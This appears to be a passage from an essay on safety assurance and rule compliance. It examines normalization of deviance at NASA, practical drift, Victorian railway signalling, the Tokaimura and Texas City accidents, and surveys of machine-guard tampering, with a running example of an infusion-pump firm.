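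Rasmussen doubted some obvious remedies. If an engineer widens the safety margin, people adapt and use up the extra room, as he discusses with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns move work back from the limit of safe operation, but only while they continue. He thought it more promising to show people where that limit is and let them practise working near it.

### Why a clean record reassures people too much

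Suppose that each departure from the rule carries a chance $p$ of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of making $n$ departures without an accident is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With the pump firm's figure of 1 in 10,000, an engineer who skips 500 reads has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing go wrong:

$$0.9999^{500} \approx 0.951$$

Each skipped read also saves twenty minutes, so the engineer has gained about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Now take 200 such engineers, spread over several firms. Together they skip 100,000 reads, and the chance that all of them avoid an accident is about 1 in 22,000:

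$$0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

If 200 people skip the read, on average they will cause ten accidents between them. Yet about 190 of them will have had no accident and could truthfully report that, in their experience, skipping the read does no harm. Developers who approve the actions of AI coding agents are in a similar position if nearly everything they approve is harmless.

The engineers infer too much from that experience. If the true risk were 1 in 170 per skipped read, an engineer would still get through 500 skipped reads without an accident about 5% of the time. So 500 uneventful skipped reads can rule out little more than risks above that level. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is nearly sixty times lower, with the same confidence would take about 30,000 skipped reads without an accident.

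The calculation treats the risk as constant, but Rasmussen's argument about layers is a reason to doubt that it is. If the testers stop checking and the risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, an engineer still has a 61% chance of getting through 500 skipped reads without an accident. Most engineers would therefore have no way to tell from their own records that the risk had risen.

### The Challenger launch decision

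NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal the joints, but engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rings.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the O-rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure bent the booster joint open, though it was designed to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. In 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that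 the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. Management kept flying the shuttle without first solving the problem.

The 1981 erosion turned out to be the deepest that anyone found on a primary ring in that type of joint on any recovered booster, so damage to those rings did not simply get worse from flight to flight. But the level and kind of damage that people at NASA and Thiokol would accept did change.

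The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People find a departure from what the design or the rules allow, judge it tolerable, and carry on. When nothing terrible happens, they come to regard the departure as normal and judge the next one against that new standard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the first acceptance of damage as the turning point. Any erosion in the joint had violated the design specification, but once engineers had accepted some, they could treat more as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. The Board compares their growing experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

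In *System Effects*, Vaughan looks back on the two shuttle disasters and explains why the warnings had little effect. Some were mixed, because flights with less damage or none followed a flight with damage, and engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Others seemed weak because the circumstances were unusual. In January 1985, after a shuttle stood on the pad through three nights of record cold, gas got past the primary O-ring and reached the backup. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. Eventually O-ring erosion became so frequent that it was routine.

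NASA also had a formal four-tier review before every launch, with open, adversarial discussion. The review didn't stop the flights, because senior officials depended on the project engineers for their analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's structure obscured how serious the damage was even though nobody was hiding it. Schedule pressure mattered too. NASA halted flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay launches to thoroughly study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

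The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the forecast by telephone for two and a half hours. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. They advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F. But the engineers had no test data on how cold affected erosion. Earlier reviews had accepted the joint, so managers expected the engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, when normally someone had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, voted without the engineers, and reversed the recommendation.

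On Vaughan's evidence, the engineers and managers largely did what NASA's rules required while the level of damage they accepted rose. She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule, but she told Times Higher Education that the actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". In July 1985, for example, after an especially worrying case of erosion, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. The booster's project manager at Marshall then "regularly waived" it, as the Presidential Commission put it. A waiver was a formal step within NASA's own procedures, though to an outsider it could look like a broken rule.

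The word "largely" matters because the Commission found that nobody reported the 1981 erosion at the top level of review before the next flight, or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system as they did other anomalies. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials. The Columbia board's report agrees with Vaughan, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out that she largely wrote the relevant chapter, so the report isn't independent confirmation.

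NASA made many changes after 1986 and then flew 87 missions without a major incident. During those years foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank, and staff came to regard it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The 87 safe missions were weak evidence that the changes had worked, because a run that long would happen about 17% of the time even if each mission carried a 1 in 50 chance of disaster.

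### What an audit of rule-following misses

Suppose the pump firm allows a release with unresolved warnings from its code-checking software, provided a senior engineer judges the risk acceptable and signs. The first release has 2 warnings. No hospital complains, so the next time the engineer accepts 4, which doesn't seem much worse than 2. Two years later, the engineer is signing for 30. Every release has the required signature, so an auditor who checks only the signatures won't notice the increase.

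The premise that people follow the rule is still true, but the warrant has failed, because a release that meets the rule is no longer likely to be safe. The same thing happens when a company loosens its written policy, except that here the wording of the rule hasn't changed.

A case that relies on human judgement about "acceptable" risk therefore also needs evidence of how much risk people accept in practice. The firm could write down the original limit of 2 warnings and the reason for it, and require every engineer who wants to exceed it to argue against that limit, because comparing a release with the previous one lets the limit creep. Counting waivers would also help. A limit that engineers waive for every release isn't a limit in practice, even if each waiver was reasonable on its own.

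### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 peacekeepers on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributed the accident to "practical drift", which he described as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

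Snook argues that people write procedures for tightly coupled work, in which one group's action quickly affects another and leaves little time to correct a mistake. On most days, though, the groups work more or less separately, so the full procedure looks like wasted effort and each group settles into a local routine that suits its own task. These routines cause no trouble until the work becomes tightly coupled again and each group acts as if the others were still following the original procedure.

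Suppose the pump firm requires its dose software team to call its alarm software team before merging any change. For months the two teams' changes are unrelated, so the dose team stops calling. Then it changes the unit the pump uses to record flow. The alarm software still reads the values in the old unit, and the alarm team assumes the dose team would have called about a change like this.

Rasmussen's model predicts that the calls will stop, since they take effort and seem to achieve nothing. Snook adds that the danger comes partly from other people's trust in the rule. If both teams knew that the calls had stopped, they could check the units themselves. An assurance case can make this worse by giving everyone a document that describes a safeguard that no longer exists. Snook's account gives another reason to distrust an average compliance rate, since the few calls that matter may be among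 those the teams skip.

### The hindsight objection

All of these accounts begin with a disaster and work backwards. Rasmussen cites Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that organisations migrate towards accidents under cost pressure. He doesn't compare them with organisations that faced the same pressure, departed from their rules as far and never had an accident. By his own account, people almost never follow rules exactly, so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, whether or not it contributed.

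The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff also showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more likely than other people do. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, compared flying with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this comparison is possible only in hindsight. NASA's staff judged each launch to be safe, whereas someone playing Russian roulette knows they might be about to die.

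A related complaint is that people call the same behaviour drift when it ends badly and good judgement when it doesn't. Erik Hollnagel argues in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that everyday adjustments are the reason work usually goes well and sometimes goes badly. If the shuttle had never failed, engineers might now cite the decision to fly with slightly eroded rings as a sensible response to an over-cautious specification. Snook seems to have felt this difficulty, since he titled part of his conclusion "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?"

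One accident also provides little evidence for choosing between theories. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, attribute the same shootdown to inadequate control at each level of the organisation, and their account may fit the facts as well as Snook's does.

This objection seems right about the bigger claims, because a handful of disasters can't show how often departures from rules lead to accidents. But it doesn't affect the arithmetic of uneventful departures, which doesn't depend on an accident having happened. It also has less force against the claim that NASA's standards moved, because much of the evidence for that comes from documents written before the launch. Ray, for example, objected to the joint in 1977, nine years earlier.

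### What to measure beforehand

The Challenger commission printed two plots of O-ring damage against temperature. One showed only the flights with damage, and the other included the flights without it. The first plot can't show whether damage was more common in the cold, because it leaves out the undamaged flights. People who study drift only through accidents have the same problem, so they also need to study ordinary work that never leads to harm.

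For the pump firm, this means deciding in advance how much protection the reading has to provide, then measuring it while nothing is going wrong. Rasmussen describes something similar for nuclear plants, where serious accidents are too rare to learn from. The standard for judging staff therefore comes from the assumptions in the plant's design, and operators can check each layer of protection separately.

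Suppose the firm's assurance case assumes that engineers catch 90% of dangerous faults. Every quarter the firm plants 50 known faults among the changes, including long changes and those that arrive in busy weeks, and before release it removes any that the engineers miss. It decides beforehand that 40 or fewer catches will count as a failure. Engineers who still catch 90% would fail the test about 2% of the time, and engineers whose rate had fallen to 70% would pass it about 4% of the time. The firm also samples changes at random to see which ones engineers read.

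Suppose the sample shows that engineers are skipping a fifth of the changes. If they skip corrections to the help text, spend the time they save on the dose software, and catch 46 of the planted faults, they have adapted usefully and the firm should probably rewrite its rule. If they skip the longest changes and catch 34, their drift is harmful, even if no patient has been hurt. The compliance rate is the same either way, so it can't distinguish the two cases on its own.

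Faults that reach the test team give an earlier warning than accidents do. Suppose the firm merges 10,000 changes a year, with the fault and catch rates given earlier. The testers will find about one dangerous fault a year if engineers read every change, and about nine if engineers read none. Even with no reading, hospitals would receive only one dangerous fault a year on average, and the chance of their receiving none in a given year would be more than one in three. But a low count from the testers is reassuring only if they are still testing properly, so the firm has to plant faults for them as well.

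Measurements like these, repeated across many organisations, could also test the theory of drift. Rasmussen's model implies that checks become less thorough over time, and faster where the pressure for output is greater. Researchers would have to record both the thoroughness of checks and the pressure before anyone knew which organisations would have accidents, and keep those that had none in the data. If practice changed in no consistent direction, or if people cut steps without losing protection, the model would be wrong about those organisations.

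## Rules that failed on railways and in nuclear and chemical plants

Victorian railways provide nearly the comparison needed to test for drift. In the early 1870s, some British lines kept trains apart with equipment while others relied mostly on staff rules, and government inspectors counted collisions on both.

### Keeping trains apart by the clock

In 1873 Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson told the House of Commons that British trains going at 40 miles an hour needed at least 550 yards to stop (Hansard, *Railway Accidents Resolution*). Drivers often couldn't see that far, so on many railways station staff held each train until a set number of minutes after the last one had left.

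A clock shows only when the earlier train left. If that train breaks down two miles along the line, the next train soon catches up, so the rules also required a guard to walk back along the track and stop any approaching train.

The argument that trains wouldn't collide therefore depended on people following two rules. Station staff had to wait out the interval even when trains were running late, and guards had to set off at once even if the driver expected to be moving again in two minutes. Captain H. W. Tyler, a government railway inspector, warned in 1856 that a five-minute interval did not make the public safe in cases like the accident he was investigating. A later American commission, in a report printed in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set, described the instructions about flags and lanterns as "often hard to enforce".

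Engineers had a better method, the block system, which Lord Buckhurst explained to the House of Lords in 1873 (Hansard). Signal boxes divide a line into sections, and signalmen telegraph one another so that only one train occupies a section at a time. Buckhurst also wanted interlocking, which connects the signals to the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. A signalman who moves the wrong points then gets a danger signal. Selwin-Ibbetson wanted more brakes as well, because many trains had too few to stop quickly.

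Signalmen still have to follow a rule under the block system, and Colonel Yolland, another inspector, expected them to make mistakes with it, as with any other system. But it lets them find out whether the line ahead is clear, which they can't learn from a station clock.

The Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, recommended the block system to every company in 1854. Nearly twenty years later, the companies used it on about 4,500 of the country's 15,000 miles of railway. Earl Cowper said these were the most crowded lines, and that many other lines carried too few trains to justify the expense.

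### What the companies gained

Breaking the rules let railway staff do more work. The Earl of Aberdeen gave the example of "fly-shunting", a quick but dangerous way of sorting moving goods wagons. The companies forbade it, but staff did it with their superiors' knowledge because they couldn't get through the work otherwise. If it injured a man, the directors could refuse him compensation because he had broken the rule.

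So the company gained both from having the rule and from staff breaking it. Colonel Rich, another inspector, feared that companies issued their rules mainly to produce them after an accident, and let staff break many of them daily. Hansard records an MP quoting him in the Commons in 1871. Tyler was less suspicious of the companies' motives. He thought railway work had to go on one way or another, and where staff could not do it within the regulations, "the regulations fall into disuse".

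The people quoting these inspectors wanted Parliament to act, so they had reason to choose the worst examples. But the incentive they described is plausible, because a rule that nobody enforces doesn't reduce a company's output but still lets it shift the blame. A rule book is therefore weak evidence of what managers want their staff to do, and even weaker evidence of what the staff do.

Equipment cost money whether or not an accident happened. Selwin-Ibbetson tried to show that railways could afford it. By his figures, extending the block system across the Great Northern Railway would cost £19,924 a year, compared with the £24,190 the company had paid in accident compensation in 1871. For the Midland Railway, it would cost £58,850 a year, compared with £46,670 in compensation. His comparison favoured the block system because he counted all the compensation as avoidable, although some accidents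 had other causes, such as broken axles. A company that considered only money might reasonably have delayed extending the system.

Some opponents objected on principle. Lord Houghton thought travellers would accept a little risk in return for frequent, fast trains. He also thought companies would get better work from railway servants by letting them use their judgement than by tying them to "strict mechanical rules". Others worried that if the government chose the safety equipment, nobody would know whether to blame the government or the company for an accident.

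### Would the equipment make staff careless?

Opponents of the block system also argued that staff would rely on it and stop paying attention. Charles Francis Adams, relying on Tyler's reasoning, wrote in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* that this argument was "entitled to no weight". Rasmussen's example of anti-lock brakes raises the same worry as the opponents' argument.

Selwin-Ibbetson's figures allow a rough test because he compared six large railways that had not generally adopted the block system with five that used it widely. In 1870 the six had it on about 600 of their 6,200 miles, and the five on 1,219 of their 1,603. The rates below are his collision counts divided by the length of line.

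| Year | Collisions on the six railways | Per 1,000 miles | Collisions on the five railways | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 62 | 10.0 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 1871 | 58 | 9.3 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 1872 | 95 | 15.3 | 10 | 6.2 |

The railways with more block working had about a fifth as many collisions per mile as those with less in 1870 and 1871, and about two-fifths as many in 1872. If carelessness had cancelled out the benefit of the equipment, the two rates should have been about the same.

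The comparison is unfair because Selwin-Ibbetson chose the six railways partly for having had the most accidents for several years, so they would look worse whatever the effect of the block system. He also counted miles of line rather than trains, which would make a busier railway look more dangerous. Another MP, Mr Goldsmid, called the figures "exceedingly misleading". The minister responsible, Chichester Fortescue, said the rise in 1872 came at least partly from better reporting.

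It is fairer to compare the same railways over time. Between 1870 and 1871, the six railways more than doubled their block mileage, and their collisions fell from 62 to 58, or to 53 by another count in the same speech. That is a small change over a single year. Some signalmen and drivers may well have become less careful, but there is no evidence in these figures that they became careless enough to make the equipment useless.

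### The Armagh collision

On 12 June 1889 about 940 people, most of them children, left Armagh in the north of Ireland on a Sunday school outing to Warrenpoint. Major-General C. S. Hutchinson described what followed in the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had expected 13 vehicles and found 15. He objected, then decided his engine could manage them. James Elliott, the railway clerk in charge, had arranged for the next train's engine to help push the train uphill, but cancelled this when McGrath said he didn't need the help.

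At 10.33 the train stopped about 200 yards from the top of the slope. Elliott decided to send the front five vehicles to the next station and have the engine come back for the other ten.

Under the company's rules, the guard of a heavy train that stopped on a slope had to stay in his van until he was sure that his brake would hold, and nobody could move the train until he was back in it. A guard also had to go back 1,200 yards at once to stop any following train. Elliott instead had the rear guard get out and put stones behind the wheels, and nobody went back.

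The driver worked the train's continuous vacuum brake through a pipe running the length of the train. The brake was not automatic, so parting the pipe released it. Once the porter acting as front guard had uncoupled the train, only the hand brake in the last carriage and a few stones held the ten crowded rear vehicles. McGrath let the engine back slightly to get it started and bumped the vehicles, which crushed the stones, ran downhill for a mile and a half, and hit the next train from Armagh at about 40 miles an hour. By the time Hutchinson reported, 78 people had died.

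Elliott told Hutchinson that he had divided the train to save time. Hutchinson worked out that Elliott could not have had the whole train ready to leave the next station before 10.55. If Elliott had waited for a push from the following train, he would have got there at about the same time. Breaking the rules would therefore probably have saved him almost no time, though he must have thought on the hillside that it would save more.

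The staff at Armagh followed the interval rule, which required them to hold the next train for ten minutes, and they held it for about twenty. The premise that staff would follow the rule was true, but the warrant that following it would keep trains apart was false, because a twenty-minute gap doesn't separate trains when the one in front has stopped. Sending a guard back would have warned the following train but would not have stopped ten runaway carriages, so the most important rule was the one that required the rear guard to stay at his brake.

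According to Hutchinson, an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, because it comes on when the brake pipe separates. The block system would only have made the collision less severe, because the second train would still have been standing at Armagh, where the runaway carriages would have been going more slowly.

Hansard records that an MP afterwards asked whether the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles. In Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, another MP asked whether Hutchinson had told the company eleven years earlier that an automatic brake would have prevented a collision between two halves of a train. Both questions came from critics and don't establish the facts.

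Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act the same year, thirty-five years after the Board of Trade's first circular. Under the text in the Irish Statute Book, the Board could order companies to adopt the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes on passenger lines. The brakes had to apply themselves if their connection along the train failed, which the brake at Armagh did not do. The Board also had to consider how much traffic a line carried, which partly answered Cowper's complaint about quiet lines.

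Safety under the Act still depended partly on people following rules. Signalmen had to work the block system properly, and the law required companies to keep the brakes "in regular use in daily working", presumably because brakes protect people only if staff use them.

### Uranium at Tokaimura

The Japanese company JCO ran a plant at Tokaimura that prepared uranium for research reactors. In September 1999, three workers there were making a uranium solution for Joyo, an experimental reactor. About 18.8% of the uranium was uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. That is several times the share in ordinary reactor fuel.

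When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each neutron may split another nucleus, escape from the material, or end up in an atom that doesn't split. Physicists summarise what happens with the ratio

$$k = \frac{\text{fissions in one generation}}{\text{fissions in the generation before}}$$

If $k$ is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. At 1 it sustains itself, and the material is critical. Above 1 it grows, possibly too fast for anyone to respond.

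One way to keep $k$ below 1 is to limit the mass of uranium, because neutrons escape more easily from a small amount. Another is to keep the solution in a narrow column, where no neutron is far from the wall and so many escape. Adding solution only makes the liquid taller, so a narrow enough column, unlike a wide tank, stays safe however much anyone pours in.

The approved process used both methods. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, workers dissolved uranium oxide powder in nitric acid in one tank, then moved the solution to a storage column for mixing and on to a precipitation tank. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura*, the dissolving and storage vessels had shapes that ruled out a chain reaction, but the precipitation tank did not. For that tank, the plant relied on workers to add no more than one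 batch, or 2.4 kg of uranium.

CEA, the French atomic energy commission, has described how practice moved away from this process in stages. The plant let workers dissolve uranium in buckets and, from 1996, extended this to impure uranium. JCO's own safety group approved these changes and wrote them into the quality manual. Workers still mixed the solution in the safe columns at that point, but they later switched to the precipitation tank because its mechanical stirrer made it easier to blend several batches.

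The mass limit stayed at one batch, which was almost impossible to respect now that workers wanted to blend several full batches in the tank. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the workers dissolved the powder in a 10-litre steel bucket and poured the solution into the tank with a smaller bucket and a funnel. They seem to have put in seven batches containing about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the limit.

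On 30 September the solution went critical. The reaction lasted about 19 hours, according to *Summary of the JCO Criticality Accident in Tokai-mura and a Dose Assessment* (Tanaka, 2001). Two of the three workers later died of radiation injuries.

### Two failures with one cause

Criticality specialists guard against this kind of danger with a design rule called the double contingency principle. Under the American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1, designers should leave enough margin that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions at the same time. The standard also recommends equipment whose dimensions keep the material safe in preference to procedures that people have to follow, much as the NIOSH hierarchy ranks engineered controls above rules.

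Independence matters because of how probabilities combine. If $A$ is the failure of one barrier and $B$ the failure of the other, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that $B$ fails once $A$ has failed. Suppose each barrier fails on 1 occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together on 1 occasion in a million. If half of the people who get around one barrier also ignore the other, the chance is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

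At Tokaimura, workers mixed the solution in a tank instead of the narrow column, and they put too much uranium in the tank. These failures were linked because the workers used the tank in order to blend several batches, so once they had bypassed the column they were very likely to exceed the uranium limit as well. An assurance case that lists two safeguards has to address whether the same saving of effort would lead people to defeat both.

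The narrow column was an engineered control that worked as designed, but it protected only the solution that went through it, and nothing stopped people from bypassing it with a bucket. The safety of the process therefore also depended on the compliance premise that people would use the column. The government withdrew JCO's licence after the accident, so no better safeguard replaced the rule at that plant. A mixing tank with a safe shape would have let the workers use a stirrer without relying on them to count batches.

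### Overfilling the tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones in a tall tower. During a start-up, operators let liquid into the bottom of the tower, heat it, and control how fast it leaves. The tower overfills if much more liquid enters than leaves.

The safety argument depended on the operators following the start-up procedure to prevent this. Reliable Plant reports that Kaszniak, an investigator at the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent agency, called procedures "the least reliable safeguard". He pointed out that modern control systems can shut off the flow to a tower automatically.

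That day an operator switched the valve that controlled the tower's level to manual and closed it completely. The tower overfilled, and liquid poured into a drum whose vent stack opened straight into the air. In a preliminary account, the CSB described a "geyser-like release" of flammable liquid, which formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The operators' departures from procedure were normal for that unit. In most of its 19 start-ups between 2000 and 2005, operators had filled the tower above the range of its level instrument, and in 18 the level had swung up and down. Operators had also often run the valve by hand instead of on automatic. BP did not treat any of these start-ups as abnormal or investigate them. Since the tower had never overflowed with such results, each start-up probably made the next one look more ordinary, as each flight with eroded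 O-rings did at NASA.

The CSB found that operators departed from procedure both to finish "in a timely and efficient manner" and to protect the equipment, according to a passage from its final report quoted in Human Factors 101's *BP Texas City*. Too little liquid in the tower can damage the furnace that heats it. Operators kept the level high to avoid this familiar problem, but doing so raised the risk of a rarer and far worse one. A stricter order to follow the procedure would not have removed their worry about the furnace.

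The procedure was out of date and did not match how operators started the unit. It also gave too little guidance for the unusual start-up on 23 March. Managers allowed changes to it without the safety analysis those changes called for. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) has a section headed "Work Environment Encouraged Procedural Deviations". If managers change a procedure casually, operators can reasonably conclude that they may change it too.

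The board also blamed cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's senior executives. The operators were probably tired, after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Nobody had assigned an extra operator to the control panel, although a staffing assessment had recommended one for every start-up. These findings fit Rasmussen's account of how cost and workload push work towards the limit of safety, but they also mean that the operator at the panel was less able to notice a mistake.

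The CSB's lead investigator, Don Holmstrom, said that a properly designed drum and flare would have contained the liquid and burned off the vapour. BP had considered connecting the tower to a flare in 2002 and decided against it. After the explosion, BP said it would eliminate such vent stacks at all its US refineries. A flare doesn't stop anyone from overfilling a tower, but it makes safety depend much less on whether they do.

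### What the incentives explain

Elliott divided the train at Armagh to save time, but that doesn't explain why it had stopped on the slope. Hutchinson later sent the same engine up with as similar a load as he could arrange, and an experienced driver reached the top without difficulty. In the same experiment, the hand brake held the rear ten vehicles when the front part bumped them. Hutchinson concluded that on the day of the accident the guard had not applied the brake fully, or that one of the passengers crowded into his compartment had turned the handle. Skill and overcrowding may therefore have contributed to the accident, as well as haste.

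The workers at Tokaimura most likely didn't understand the danger. They were pouring the solution in by hand, and someone who knew that another batch might kill him would hardly add it just to make the mixing easier. If so, exceeding the limit was partly a mistake, even though leaving out the column was a deliberate departure from the approved process. EHS Today's *Human Error Causes Japan Nuclear Accident* (1999) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed both human error and serious breaches of safety principles.

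In the model where a worker weighs the saving from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, a larger penalty changes nothing if the worker thinks it has no chance of happening. Fines would probably not have stopped the workers from adding the seventh batch, but explaining why the tank had a limit might have.

The wish to finish quickly helps explain why operators at Texas City filled the tower so high, but not why the instruments gave false readings. The level instrument could not measure a tower filled beyond its range, and on the day of the accident it showed the level falling while the tower was filling. Human Factors 101 also notes that BP had no procedures for testing, maintaining or repairing five instruments that the CSB counted among the causes.

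Weak regulation is harder to separate from incentives, because it changes them. Before 1889 the Board of Trade could insist on equipment for new lines but only recommend it for existing ones. JCO used buckets for at least three years while its licence described a dissolving tank. In the United States, the CSB criticised the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, for not enforcing its rules on hazardous chemical processes at refineries such as Texas City. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that OSHA had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Those rates mostly reflect falls and cuts, so they are a poor guide to whether a tower might overflow. In each country, a company that departed from safe practice had little reason to expect a regulator to stop it.

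Before their workers had to choose whether to follow the rules, the companies could have installed safer equipment. The Great Northern of Ireland could have fitted automatic brakes, BP could have connected its tower to a flare, and JCO could have bought a stirred tank with a safe shape. A rule is usually cheaper to introduce than equipment, so pressure to save money may have shaped the safety argument before anyone signs it. An assurance case that relies on a rule should therefore explain why the organisation did not use equipment instead. If the reason was cost or slower production, the people who have to follow the rule will probably face the same pressure.

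## Guards, scanners and driver monitors that users bypassed

Replacing a rule with a device doesn't always end the dependence on compliance. People can often switch the device off, remove it or go around it, as the workers at Tokaimura did when they stopped using the narrow column. If the device slows the work as much as the rule did, they have the same reason to avoid it. The safety argument then has to assume that people will leave the device alone, instead of assuming that they will follow the rule.

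### Guards on factory machines

Many machine tools have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens, so nobody can reach the cutting tool while it is moving. NIOSH ranks engineered controls like this well above rules. But an operator setting up a new job may need to watch the moving tool up close, and the closed door can block the view.

German accident insurers kept hearing of serious injuries on machines whose guards somebody had disabled, but their statistics didn't record tampering. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires about it for the insurers' federation, HVBG (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). About 65% came from inspectors and company safety specialists, and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated just under 37% of the protective devices on machines.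 The company safety specialists estimated just under a third. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides the 37% into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily.

These are estimates by people who see many machines, and some of them probably remember the worst cases best. A full count would have required inspecting about 133,000 metalworking firms, and each firm would have had to show inspectors its machines as it normally ran them.

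Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire on 202 machines where they had found a defeated device or the staff had pointed one out. This sample gives a better idea of the reasons for tampering, but it can't show how common tampering is, because every machine in it had a defeated device. About a quarter of the operators said defeating the device made the work faster and more productive. Others wanted a better view of the work, and just over 9% said they couldn't run the process otherwise. In the larger survey, 43% of the reasons given were about time, including time saved, pressure to perform and higher production.

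Among the machines on which somebody had defeated a device to set them up or run them automatically, about 30% to 40% offered no safe way to do the task with the device working. Like the British Rail shunters, the operators of these machines couldn't both obey the rule and do the job. The machines weren't especially old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later.

Skipping a rule saves effort once, but defeating a device can save it on every later job. Someone who weighs only the costs and benefits will leave the device in place when

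$$n h \le b + \pi F + m$$

where $h$ is the time or effort the device costs on each job, $n$ is the number of jobs until somebody restores it, and $b$ is the effort of defeating it. As before, $\pi F$ is the expected penalty and $m$ is whatever the person gets out of complying for its own sake. Apfeld and colleagues report that defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average. If a guard adds 2 minutes to each job, an operator who defeats it has recovered the 12 minutes by the sixth job.

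Defeating a device also affects people who had no part in the decision. Operators who had defeated a device for one task left it defeated for automatic running in 69% of cases. About 5% of operators didn't know that a device on their machine had been defeated. At the pump firm, an engineer who skips one read doesn't make the next change any less protected, but an operator who disables a guard may put everyone on the next shift at risk.

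Operators rated the hazard from the defeated device lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, at an average of 2.53 against 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Apfeld and colleagues think the operators had learned from experience that nothing usually happens. An engineer gets the same false reassurance from skipping 500 reads without incident. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on these machines, though not all of them were caused by the tampering.

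Managers often shared the operators' motive. About 60% of operators said their firm tolerated tampering, 14% said the firm expected it, and 83% saw some benefit to the firm. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to tamper. An assurance case that relies on supervisors to keep the guards working therefore has to account for what supervisors gain by tolerating tampering.

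### Did tampering become less common?

DGUV, the insurers' successor body, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. Its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, and 57.3% of respondents thought the problem had shrunk over the previous ten years.

The fall from 37% to 27.2% looks encouraging, but the earlier survey covered metalworking and asked about devices, while the later one covered many industries and asked about machines. For wood and metal firms alone, the later figure was 39.6% of machines. That doesn't prove that things got worse, because a machine with several devices counts if people have defeated any one of them. If each machine had three devices and people defeated 15% of devices at random, about 39% of machines would have at least one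 defeated device:

$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 0.39$$

The later survey is more informative about which devices people bypass less often. In that survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with switches. Only 14.9% said the same of devices like light barriers, which stop the machine when a hand breaks a beam. DGUV suggests that people find light barriers less of a hindrance because there is no door to open and close. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

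Respondents who said managers tolerated tampering estimated that safeguards had been bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% among those who said managers didn't. DGUV takes this as evidence that managers have a huge influence. Firm size may explain some of the difference, because small firms had both more tolerant managers and more tampering. But even if managers' attitudes explain all of it, tampering was still common where they didn't tolerate it.

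### Barcode scanners in hospitals

Many hospitals use barcodes to check that a patient gets the right medicine. A nurse scans the medicine and then the patient's wristband, and the software alerts the nurse if the medicine doesn't match that patient's orders. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and record a reason. The nurse can also override the check when a barcode won't scan.

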